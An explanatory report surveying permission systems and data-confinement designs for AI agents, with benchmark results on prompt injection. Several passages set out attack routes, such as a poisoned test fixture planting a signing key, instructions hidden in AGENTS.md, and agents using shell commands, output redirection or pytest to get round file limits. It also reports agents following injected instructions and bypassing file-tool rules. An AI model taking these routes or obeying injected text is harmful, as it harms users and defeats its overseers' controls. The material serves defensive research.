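Errors in the contract cause errors in PORTICO's decisions. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this by altering the timeout contract. Removing the rule for the serialization file blocked the repair, and adding that file to the starting set exposed it for the whole task. Adding a rule that wrongly allowed the packaging note led to the expected violation.

Templates reduce the work of writing contracts. Eight of them covered all 70 tasks in the paper's collection. They also reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures in a test on held-out tasks, but those tasks came from the same collection. The paper did not measure how long a contract takes to write or whether two people would write the same one.

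Instruction files for coding agents suggest that the work would be considerable. In the files of 64 software projects, Zheng and colleagues found 1,127 rules that software could in principle check. Only 26% included everything needed to enforce them. Another 64% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the full set of tests, and 9% depended on the current task. A company could write the self-contained rules once and reuse them, but the task-dependent rules would need attention every time.

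The agent has much of this knowledge, but an agent that might follow injected instructions should not write its own permissions. ActPlane addresses this by loading the rules before the agent starts and letting the agent add restrictions but never remove any. An agent can write those first rules too. In a test on 361 personal-assistant tasks, agent-written rules prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without them.

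Asking users to write the rules may not work much better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants set a rule in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Others decided whether to approve each action individually or had a model review the actions.

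The people who set rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those who approved each action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and later approved many of the actions they should have refused. They saw fewer prompts, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules.

A contract that lists files is much more specific than four broad rules, so it might protect people better, but it would also take them more effort. For a single upload, Maria's choice in the file dialog and her approval of the website already supply most of what a contract would contain. Contracts make more sense for work that a team repeats often, since the team can correct a template after the first few failures.

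## CapScope: permissions kept outside the model

PORTICO needs someone to write a contract before the agent starts. CapScope instead has a language model draft the permissions, using only the user's request and the names of the project's files. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev built it for coding agents that divide a job among several subagents (*Authority Is Not a String*, 2026).

In CapScope, the agent writes ordinary paths such as `src/api.py` instead of handles, and the host checks each path against a table of permissions that the model can't read or change. Each subagent has its own table, so two subagents on the same job can have different permissions.

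### Setting and checking permissions

Bouras and colleagues define a capability as a pair, `Cap[e, φ]`. The effect `e` is read, write or execute. The scope predicate `φ` is a test that a tool call's arguments pass or fail. For example, `Cap[write, path is inside src/]` covers an edit to `src/api.py`, but not an edit to `setup.py` or a shell command.

In simplified form, the host does three things with these pairs:

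```
mint(request, file_names):
    proposal = permissions a model predicts the job will need
    ceiling, table[orchestrator] = validate and compile proposal

derive(subagent, requested):
    table[subagent] = each requested permission that
                      some permission in ceiling fully covers

invoke(agent, tool, arguments):
    refuse unless table[agent] has some Cap[e, φ]
           where e = effect of tool and φ(arguments) is true
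```

**Minting** happens before the agent reads a file or runs a command. The host makes a separate model call with the request and file names but no file contents. Ordinary code then turns the model's prediction into a permission ceiling for the whole job and a table for the orchestrator, the main agent that delegates work. Injected text can't raise the ceiling because the agent reads it only after minting is finished. If the job needs more, the host can ask the user to approve one extra permission.

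Someone who contributes files to a project might get around this by putting an instruction in a file name. Bouras and colleagues did not test that attack.

**Deriving** narrows permissions for a subagent. The orchestrator requests the permissions the subagent is likely to need, and the host drops any that the ceiling doesn't cover. Write access to `src/` can become write access to `src/parser.py`, but not the reverse. The host can compare the request with the ceiling because it stores scopes as folder prefixes and lists of permitted commands, which are much easier to compare than arbitrary code.

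An orchestrator whose own table is read-only can still give a subagent write access, because the host checks the request against the ceiling. In a pure capability system, by contrast, a program can pass on only permissions it holds.

**Invoking** is the check at each tool call. The host resolves `..` and symbolic links before it compares a path with the table. It splits a compound shell command and checks every part, so permission to run `pytest`, a Python test runner, doesn't also permit `pytest && curl`.

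### A poisoned test result

Suppose a developer asks for a fix to some failing login tests. The orchestrator has one subagent, the runner, run the tests, and will later have another, the patcher, change the code. The ceiling and the runner's table are:

```
ceiling:   read project/    write src/    run pytest, mypy src/
runner:    read tests/                    run pytest
```

An attacker has planted a test fixture, setup code that runs with the tests. The fixture prints a fake notice from the project's build system that a signing key has changed and that the new one must go into `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker chose that key and could use it to forge login tokens.

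CapScope blocks this edit because the runner's table contains no write capability. A list of forbidden actions wouldn't stop it, because the edit changes an ordinary source file and involves no password file or download. A single policy for the whole job wouldn't stop it either, because the patcher has to write in `src/`.

The runner can still report the message to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator acted on it by instructing the patcher to change the key, a patcher with write access to all of `src/` could do so.

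### Results of 300 runs

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They hid an instruction in one of five places: the README, a file of agent instructions called `AGENTS.md`, a skill file (a reusable prompt), a comment in the source code, or the test output. The instruction was to do something plausible but unnecessary, such as running one of the project's own utilities, and it left a marker on disk if it succeeded. They ran each combination three times under four sets of permissions. All runs used Qwen3.5-Flash and the same division of work among an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier.

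| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user can do | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per job, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference, because the injected actions looked like normal project work. The fairest comparison is with the shared policy, which a model also wrote before the agent read any untrusted text. CapScope completed as many repairs as the shared policy and let through far fewer attacks.

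Under CapScope, the model attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the host blocked nearly all of these attempts. The model was no harder to fool than in the other conditions. A stronger model would probably have made fewer attempts, which would shrink the gap between CapScope and those conditions.

Surapani and colleagues recommend judging such systems not only on attacks stopped but also on wrongly blocked actions, delay and the burden on users. CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the first model call had left out the write permission the repair needed. In two others, the runner proposed the right edit but the orchestrator never passed it to the patcher. The last three had working code but ran out of time.

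On average, CapScope also took more than twice as long as an agent with full permissions, partly because the model repeated blocked calls. It did this in 27 of the 34 runs with an attempted attack. A user watching the agent could have stopped it after the first refusal, but these runs had no user.

**The three attacks that got through** all came from `AGENTS.md`, which the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues give two causes. A subagent may receive more permissions than its subtask needs, such as write access to a folder when it has to change one file. Injected text can also influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask, so the subagent receives the permission the attacker wants. The host's code can contribute to this, because it adds permissions a subagent's role seems to require if the orchestrator leaves them out.

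In both cases the ceiling allowed the injected action, so the host correctly enforced a table that was wrong. The host could fix every subagent's permissions at the start, along with the ceiling, but then the orchestrator couldn't adapt them to what it learns about the bug. The experiment's attacks used the same text in all five places. An attacker who knew about CapScope could write instructions targeting the orchestrator's delegation, and might succeed more often.

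The experiment provides little evidence about reading files, because its attacks involved writing files or running programs, and all subagents could read the whole project in every condition.

### Narrower permissions for subagents

*AgentCap* narrows permissions differently. When an agent delegates, the new token must keep the same action and resource. It can't allow more calls or last longer than the original, and it must permit fewer further delegations. The gateway checks the whole chain of tokens back to the first one. Because the resource must stay the same, an agent that can edit a folder can't use *AgentCap* to give a subagent just one of the files, although it can limit the subagent to a single call. CapScope can narrow the files but has no field for time or number of calls, and Maria's tax return would need both kinds of limit.

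Claude Code mainly limits subagents by tool. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the built-in subagents inherit the main conversation's permission rules, and the ones for exploring code and planning can't use the tools that write or edit files. Developers can define a subagent with its own list of tools. A developer could leave the editing tool off a runner's list, but a tool list can't restrict a patcher to `src/`. The runner could also still write files through the shell, which it would need to run tests.

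### Permission tables compared with handles

Bouras and colleagues call CapScope a reference monitor, meaning a component that checks every attempt to use a resource. They don't call it an object-capability system, because it separates a file's name, which the model supplies as text, from the permission to use the file, which the host supplies from its table.

Purdue University lecture slides on the work of Miller and colleagues list "capabilities as rows" and "object capabilities" as separate models. CapScope fits the first model, since each of its tables is a row of the grid of programs and files described at the start.

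Replacing the paths with handles would not change the outcome of the poisoned test. The runner would have no handle for writing to `keys.py`, just as its table now has no entry allowing that. As with Maria's file reference, most of the protection comes from the host's record.

Handles would change delegation more. CapScope's orchestrator describes a subtask in words and requests permissions separately, so the description can name one file while the request covers a whole folder. If the orchestrator instead gave the patcher a handle for the file it has to edit, the handle would both identify the file and limit the patcher to it. Injected text could still make the orchestrator choose the wrong handle.

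Handles would also avoid some mistakes with file paths. CapScope has to resolve a path before it checks the table, and the tool then presumably opens the file by that path. This would leave the same gap between checking and opening that OpenClaw had. A handle could refer directly to a file the host had already identified.

But programming depends on paths, which appear in import statements, error messages and test commands. An agent that saw `src/auth/login.py` in an error message would need a way to get the matching handle. It would also need a handle for the folder before it could create a file there. A table of paths is probably more practical for a coding agent. Maria's upload involves one existing file that she has chosen, so a handle suits it well.

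CapScope's permissions also last for the whole session. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) credits CapScope with keeping permissions outside the model and separating subagents, but notes that it doesn't determine how permissions should change when the evidence behind them changes.

### The shell problem

A rule about files is only useful if it covers every way of accessing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the rules applied to the host's own file tools but not to shell commands, so agents that couldn't read or delete a file with those tools used `cat` or `rm` instead. An earlier draft of the paper attributed 65% of all the damage to shell commands.

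A host that blocks `rm` also has to consider `unlink`, `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove`. CapScope is stricter because it lists the commands an agent may run and refuses the rest. But a permitted command can still do much more than a reader would expect from its name.

CapScope lets every agent use commands such as `grep`, `find` and `ls` without applying the agent's read limits to them. The runner's table covers only `tests/`, but the runner could use `grep` to print Maria's private SSH key.

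A shell command can redirect its output to a file with `>`. CapScope removes the redirection before it checks the command, so the runner could use `grep` to copy the attacker's key from a test file into `src/auth/keys.py` despite having no write capability.

`pytest` imports and runs project code that the host hasn't checked, which is a gap in both CapScope and PORTICO. In the poisoned test, the attacker's fixture could change `keys.py` directly, without deceiving the agent. CapScope gives more protection when the attacker controls only text, such as a README.

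Bouras and colleagues acknowledge all three limits and leave them for a sandbox beneath CapScope to handle. Like ActPlane's checks, the sandbox would also cover the programs that a command starts.

Claude Code has such a sandbox, but it is off by default. Anthropic says it applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, so a `denyRead` entry in the sandbox settings doesn't stop the Read tool. A developer who wants to protect a file has to block access in both the sandbox settings and the permission rules. The sandbox doesn't cover local MCP servers either.

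By default, commands in the sandbox can write anywhere in the working folder, so a test could still replace `keys.py`. A developer could probably reproduce the split between runner and patcher by blocking shell writes to `src/` and giving the editing tool only to the patcher. They would also have to turn off the option that lets Claude Code retry a failed command outside the sandbox.

In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work because it blocked test suites, builds or access to graphics processors, or left valuable files exposed inside its boundary. Repeated offers to rerun a command without the sandbox also led users to disable it.

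### When an agent needs whole folders

The objection that some tasks need access to many files applies especially to coding agents, since a single test may load dozens of modules. Some of the files an agent needs are outside the project, such as configuration files and the shared folders where package managers install software. CapScope's experiment doesn't resolve this objection, because its repairs were small and its permissions already covered whole folders. Bouras and colleagues expect large refactors to cause more missing permissions and more approval requests.

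**AC4A** organises permissions as a tree. Each permission combines an action with a place in the tree and covers everything below that place. For example, an agent might try to search `src/` and `tests/` when the user has granted read access only to `src/`. AC4A subtracts the granted permissions from the required ones, which leaves read access to `tests/`, so it refuses the call and shows the user what is missing.

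Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this in case studies with a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the calendar for June 2026 could not read July or add an event in June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user granted permission for that flight. The same permissions worked for an agent that called the services directly and for one that used their websites, where AC4A covered the off-limits parts of the page. The case studies show that the checks work, but they don't measure attacks stopped or tasks completed. Files appear only as an example in the design.

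AC4A would handle a software project less well. It has no exceptions, so a user who grants access to a project folder also grants access to the password file inside it. It also relies on the application's developer to write a function that identifies which permissions each call needs. That is feasible for a calendar, but nobody can write a reliable function for arbitrary shell commands, because the files that `pytest` opens depend on the code it runs. Permissions also stay in force until the user removes them. Sharma and Grossman discuss single-use permissions but have not built them.

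*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes **YoloFS**, which puts the controls in the filesystem. YoloFS is a layer in the Linux kernel between the agent's commands and the disk, so it checks a file access the same way whether it comes from `cat` or from a test. Each path has one of five rules: allow, ask, ask before writing, read-only or deny. A folder's rule covers its contents unless a more specific rule overrides it, so the user can allow the project folder but deny the password file in it.

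When a command tries to open a file that requires a decision, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that file, so users don't have to write all the rules in advance. The user can apply the answer once or save it as a rule. If the user doesn't reply in time, YoloFS denies access.

YoloFS also holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state. If the attacker's fixture replaced `keys.py`, the change would appear in this list, and the developer could reject it before it reached the real file.

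One test used 11 routine commands that also did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten cases and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it took the changes for normal behaviour, but the user could still reject them. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easier to notice than in a large project.

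On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS also reduced the average number of times Claude Code needed the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS, using a sandbox that lets commands write in the project folder.

YoloFS stores one set of rules per project, so a rule that let the patcher write in `src/` would presumably let the runner write there too. For that reason, it doesn't replace CapScope's separate tables, but the two designs could work together if the host gave the filesystem a different set of rules for each subagent.

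YoloFS can't undo a read. If an agent working in a project folder tried to open Maria's tax return, YoloFS would by default prompt her for permission first. But like the desktop permissions, it doesn't control where the contents go once the agent has read them.

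## Keeping file contents from leaking after a permitted read

Suppose Maria asks her agent to summarise `contract.txt`, a confidential contract, and email the summary to her lawyer. Any file permission has to let the agent read the file, but a prompt injection could then make the model paste a clause into a message to someone else. CapScope would not stop this, because its tables don't track what a file contained. A sandbox would not stop it either. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can leak a private file just by reading it and then calling its own hosted model, and that a sandbox normally permits both.

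Several systems therefore keep a file's contents away from the model that decides what to do. That model gets a placeholder for the text, much like Maria's handle for a file, and trusted software controls where the text can go.

### CaMeL: a plan written before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, an early system of this kind, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. As Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, describe the pattern, one model can call tools but never sees untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but cannot call tools. In CaMeL, the first model also writes its whole plan as a program before the agent reads any data. A simplified plan for Maria's request would be:

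```
text    = read_file("contract.txt")
summary = ask_second_model("Summarise this contract", text)
send_email("lawyer@firm.example", summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. The first model has the names `text` and `summary` but not their contents. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who is allowed to receive it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they restrict data rather than give a program permission to act. The summary inherits the contract's label, so the interpreter sends it to the lawyer only if the lawyer is allowed to receive the contract.

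If the contract contains an instruction to email a competitor, the second model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for sending email and can't change the plan. It could still write a misleading summary. It also processes the full contract, so if it runs on a provider's servers, the provider receives the text.

Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tasks in which tool results contain malicious instructions. In the 2025 figures that Odersky and colleagues reproduce, one of 963 attacks on CaMeL succeeded with OpenAI's o4-mini and none with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed 62.5% to 81.4% of tasks, depending on the area.

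CaMeL has two main drawbacks. Because the plan is fixed, the agent can't adapt to what it reads. If Maria asked it to do whatever the contract requires by Friday, the first model could not write the plan without knowing what the contract says. The labels also block legitimate work. Zhou and colleagues reran CaMeL with four 2026 models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. It completed 13 to 17 of them without its rules on who may receive data, and 4 to 6 with the rules.

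Later systems address some of these problems. For example, Prudentia lets the user approve individual actions, and GAAP is designed to keep private data even from the model's provider.

### SecureClaw: a handle for the contents and a check before sending

Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, let the agent plan step by step, as an ordinary agent does, but put trusted software on both sides of it. A gateway handles everything the agent reads, and a separate program called the executor carries out every action that affects the outside world. If Maria wanted the contract itself sent to her lawyer, this would happen:

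1. The agent asks to read the contract. The gateway stores the text and returns a handle, such as `DOC_17`, with a short excerpt.
2. The agent proposes emailing `DOC_17` to the lawyer.
3. The gateway adds the caller's identity and the session, which the agent can't alter. A policy engine then approves or refuses that exact request.
4. The executor checks that the approval matches the request, is recent and has not served before. Only then does it replace `DOC_17` with the contract and send the email.

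The handle's record contains the caller, the session, an expiry time, the document's version and the destinations that may receive it. These are most of the fields in the record for Maria's tax return. The record has no use count, but each approval works only once.

To tie an approval to one request, the gateway computes a code with HMAC, the function that macaroons use:

`h = HMAC(k, intent, caller, session, inputs, context)`

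Here `k` is a secret key that the agent doesn't have. The intent is the type of action, such as sending an email, and the context includes the recipient and the document's version. The executor recomputes `h` before it acts. If the agent changes the recipient after the approval, the codes differ and the executor refuses.

The gateway creates the excerpt with fixed rules instead of a model. It keeps up to eight items from a list and the first 512 characters of a text field. It replaces email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with placeholders, and removes some known signs of injected instructions. For Maria's contract, the excerpt would be the opening lines, which probably name the parties. The agent's model wouldn't receive the later clauses, so the agent could forward the contract but couldn't write the summary Maria originally asked for.

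Ma and Schmid ran SecureClaw on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench test whether attacks can redirect an agent's actions, and AgentLeak checks whether private data appears in an agent's answers, its messages to other agents or their shared memory.

| Benchmark | Attacked runs | Attacks or leaks, no defence | Attacks or leaks, SecureClaw | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SecureClaw |
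|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 629 | 31.5% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 56.6% |
| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 91.7% | 0% | 0.9% | 88.9% |
| AgentLeak | 496 | 94.0% | 3.2% | Not reported | 74.6% |

These runs used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that is easy to mislead. SecureClaw also blocked all 2,000 Agent Security Bench attacks with each of four other models. Without a defence, 64.6% of the attacks succeeded against one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna.

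The main drawback is that completion of AgentDojo tasks without an attack fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. The figures also depend on trusted code that replaced placeholders with the real values AgentDojo's tools and scoring program expected. In separate runs, turning this replacement off reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 52.6% to 44.8%.

In an adapted test on the same AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL let through none of the 629 attacks, compared with four for SecureClaw, but it completed only 31.0% of the attacked tasks and 29.9% of those without an attack.

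SecureClaw adds little delay. A local policy check took about 15 milliseconds on average, while a model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond. When the executor refuses a request, it suggests a safe alternative, such as saving a draft for approval. On a sample of 50 Agent Security Bench tasks, these suggestions raised task completion from 70% to 86% without letting any attack through.

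SecureClaw needs both handles and its executor check. In 24 attacked AgentLeak scenarios, SecureClaw with only the executor check leaked private data through messages between agents five times. With only handles, it never leaked that way. The sample is small, but a full comparison supports the same conclusion. Faramesh, which checks only actions, blocked every attack on Agent Security Bench but leaked in as many AgentLeak scenarios as an agent with no defence.

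Handles alone would not stop an agent from making an unauthorised payment. Ma and Schmid tested the executor with 25 forged, altered, expired or repeated requests and four valid ones. It refused all 25 and accepted the four.

### Checking the agent's code before it runs

Odersky and colleagues have the agent write short programs in Scala 3. Their system, TACIT, runs a program only if the Scala compiler accepts it. A capability in TACIT is an ordinary program object, such as one that gives access to a folder, and the compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code can use.

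This program reads a file:

```
requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  fs.access("/data/notes.txt").read()
}
```

The object `fs` gives access to `/data` and is valid only between the braces. The agent could try to keep that access by returning a function that reads the file later:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("/data/notes.txt").read()
}
```

The compiler rejects this version because the function's type, which is the compiler's description of it, records that the function uses `fs`, and nothing that leaves the braces may depend on `fs`. The permission therefore ends with the block of code, without a timer or a trusted event. The folder limit is enforced when the program runs. The compiler may accept a request for a path outside `/data`, but TACIT blocks the program from opening the file.

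Confidential files need a further restriction, because the first program returns the text to the agent. TACIT lets the user mark a folder as classified. Files in it arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`, which the agent can't open:

```
val contract = readClassified("/data/secret/contract.txt")
contract.map { text => text.length }      // accepted
contract.map { text => println(text) }    // rejected
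```

`map` applies a function to the hidden text and puts the result in a new wrapper. It accepts only pure functions, which hold no capabilities and so can't print, write a file or contact a website. The compiler therefore rejects the last line, which tries to print, but accepts the line before it. The length computed there also stays hidden from the agent.

The agent summarises the contract by passing the wrapped text to a separate model that the user trusts, normally one running on the user's own computer. The summary comes back wrapped. When the agent prints it, Maria sees the summary in her terminal, but the agent's model receives only `Classified(****)`.

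The agent still can't email the summary to her lawyer, because an ordinary email tool needs unwrapped text. A developer would have to provide a tool that accepts the wrapped summary and sends it only to approved recipients.

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of passwords and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets, either directly or under a pretext. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret in any of its 131 runs. Without it, Claude revealed secrets twice and MiniMax 11 times.

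The wrapper didn't reduce usefulness in this test. Claude completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without it, partly because Claude sometimes stopped to warn about an injection when it ran without the wrapper. However, the tasks suited TACIT well because a trusted local model could do the confidential part.

Writing Scala didn't hurt the models' performance much either. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models completed 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without it.

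### LACUNA: adapting to the hidden text

In TACIT, the agent writes the function for `map` without seeing the contract, so the function can't adapt to the contract's contents. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by letting a running program request more code from a model. The system compiles the new code as if a programmer had written it at that point, and runs it only if it passes every check.

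Inside `map`, such a request can go to the trusted local model:

```
contract.map { text =>
  local.agent[Report]("find unusual clauses and analyse each")
}
```

The local model reads the contract and writes code to suit it. If the contract has a payment schedule, for example, the code could add up the payments. The compiler still requires a pure function, so the new code can't send the text anywhere. The hosted model, which wrote the outer program, never receives the contract.

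LACUNA also rejects a whole piece of code if the compiler detects an error in any part of it. If the first line changes a file and the second contains such an error, neither line runs. With separate tool calls, the file would already have changed by the time the error appeared.

The table combines results from both papers on AgentDojo. The percentages are completed tasks, and each row covers about 950 attacks.

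| System and model | Banking | Office | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, o4-mini | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| TACIT, o4-mini | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| LACUNA, o4-mini | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| LACUNA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |

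Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's results as comparable to CaMeL's, but with o4-mini, TACIT completed far fewer office and Slack tasks than CaMeL. AgentDojo counted one attack against TACIT as successful, but it was harmless. The agent booked the right hotel and then quoted a review that recommended another.

These figures provide little evidence about the wrapper's guarantee. TACIT's instructions to the model for AgentDojo state that actions with side effects inside `map` run immediately, so this version apparently didn't require pure functions there.

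Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that LACUNA can't stop an attacker from misusing a permission that the task needs. LACUNA can also make an agent less useful. On 392 customer-service tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. They call this "on par", which understates the 14-point gap.

### File tokens in Haskell

Zhou and colleagues built a similar system, Elba, in the language Haskell. One of their case studies replaces ordinary file paths with tokens. The agent's program starts with a token for one folder, here called `root`, and can narrow it:

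```
readRIO (root // "contract.txt")    -- accepted
readRIO "/etc/passwd"               -- rejected
```

`readRIO` accepts only a token, so the compiler rejects the second line, which passes text instead. The `//` operator creates a token for something inside the folder. It follows symbolic links and rejects any path that resolves outside the folder.

This is a compromise between CapScope's tables and random handles. The agent can use file names it finds in error messages, but only with a token it already holds. It can also limit a subagent to one file by giving it a token for that file. The check happens when the program creates the token, so the gap between checking and opening may remain.

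These tokens control only which files the agent opens, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure how well they work. To control where the contents go, Elba uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that labels data. Once a program has read confidential text, LIO restricts where that program can write. A subagent can read the contract in an isolated part of the program and return a labelled summary. The main agent can pass the summary to an email tool without seeing it, and the tool checks the label and the recipient. Maria's request would need this kind of tool in TACIT.

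All four of the 2026 models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted every AgentDojo Slack attack even without LIO's rules, so they simulated a worse case by giving subagents the attacker's text as their only instruction. Without the rules, up to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the rules, none succeeded in 2,940 runs, after they corrected 29 scoring errors by hand. But the rules also blocked legitimate actions, and the share of completed tasks fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

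With its rules on, Elba completed 8 to 10 of the 21 ordinary Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. Elba can plan again after reading something, which probably explains part of the difference, but the two systems also enforced different rules. Elba took about three times as long because it calls the model more often.

### One contract in three designs

| | What the planning model sees | Where the full text is used | What may leave |
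|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Names such as `text` and `summary` | In the interpreter and a second model without tools | Whatever the label allows that recipient to receive |
| SecureClaw | A handle and the opening lines | In the executor, when it sends the email | The contract, in an approved request, and the opening lines |
| TACIT and LACUNA | `Classified(****)` | In pure functions and a trusted local model | Text shown to Maria or saved in a classified folder; anything else needs a special tool |

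If Maria only wants to forward the contract, the agent doesn't need to read it, and her original file reference would work and be much simpler. The differences matter when the agent has to act on the contents, such as when she asks it to email her landlord only if the contract contains a penalty clause.

CaMeL's plan can include that condition. The second model looks for the clause, and the interpreter uses the answer without showing it to the first model. SecureClaw's agent can decide correctly only if the excerpt includes the clause. In TACIT, the local model can find the clause, but its answer stays wrapped and a pure function can't send an email, so Maria has to read the answer and decide herself.

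Sending the email also tells the landlord that the clause exists, even if the message doesn't quote it. TACIT prevents this leak by default, but then the agent can't do what Maria asked.

### How contents can still get out

**Excerpts and summaries.** Ma and Schmid tested their excerpts on 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive detail. In 35 pairs the excerpts differed too, so the agent's model could have told the two inputs apart. The placeholders hid email addresses and account numbers in standard formats, but not names written as plain text or anything in the first 512 characters of a message.

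A summary can be as sensitive as the original, since a single paragraph can contain the price and termination date, which may be all a competitor wants. CaMeL's label and TACIT's wrapper therefore carry over to the summary. A developer who removed them because the summary is short would leave those details unprotected.

These systems protect only data that someone has marked as sensitive. If Maria saved the contract in an ordinary folder, TACIT would return it to the agent as plain text.

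Missing even a small share of sensitive fields can expose private data. When Ma and Schmid randomly left 1% of sensitive fields unprotected, private values leaked in 18 of 496 attacked AgentLeak scenarios. With 10% unprotected, values leaked in 65. An automatic detector found 99.2% of the sensitive fields but missed at least one in 117 of 996 tasks.

Marking too much did far less harm than marking too little. When SecureClaw also hid up to 20% of the harmless fields, nothing leaked and the agent still completed about 82% of tasks. This favours hiding a whole record or folder by default, at least for structured data like AgentLeak's. But if a whole contract is hidden, the agent can't answer questions about it unless a trusted model can read it.

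All four successful attacks on SecureClaw in AgentDojo used actions that its policy allowed. In three, the attacker chose the recipient or account, and in the fourth the agent changed the wrong item. The executor verified that each request matched its approval, but the policy should not have approved those requests. Claude's network filter also allowed uploads to Anthropic's address without checking whose account received them. For Maria's contract, the policy should name her lawyer's exact address, because a rule that allowed any address at the law firm would let an attacker use an injected instruction to send the contract to the wrong person there.

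File contents can also leak through the agent's final answer, which is another approved output channel. The final answer accounted for 15 of the 16 AgentLeak scenarios in which SecureClaw still leaked. Such a leak may be harmless if only Maria reads the answer, but not if the agent answers customers.

**Misleading summaries.** An attack can do harm without leaking anything. If the other party drafted the contract, they could hide an instruction in it telling the local model to leave out the penalty clause. The summary would stay confidential and go to the right lawyer, but it would be wrong. Odersky and colleagues explicitly say that TACIT does not guarantee correct results.

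**Timing and outside programs.** TACIT also doesn't prevent leaks through timing. A pure function could run longer if the contract contains a certain word, and the agent could learn this by measuring the delay. Each test reveals very little, but an agent could run many. Outside programs are a bigger gap because, as with CapScope, a permitted command could print the contract. Sensitive work therefore also needs a sandbox that keeps commands away from the classified folder.
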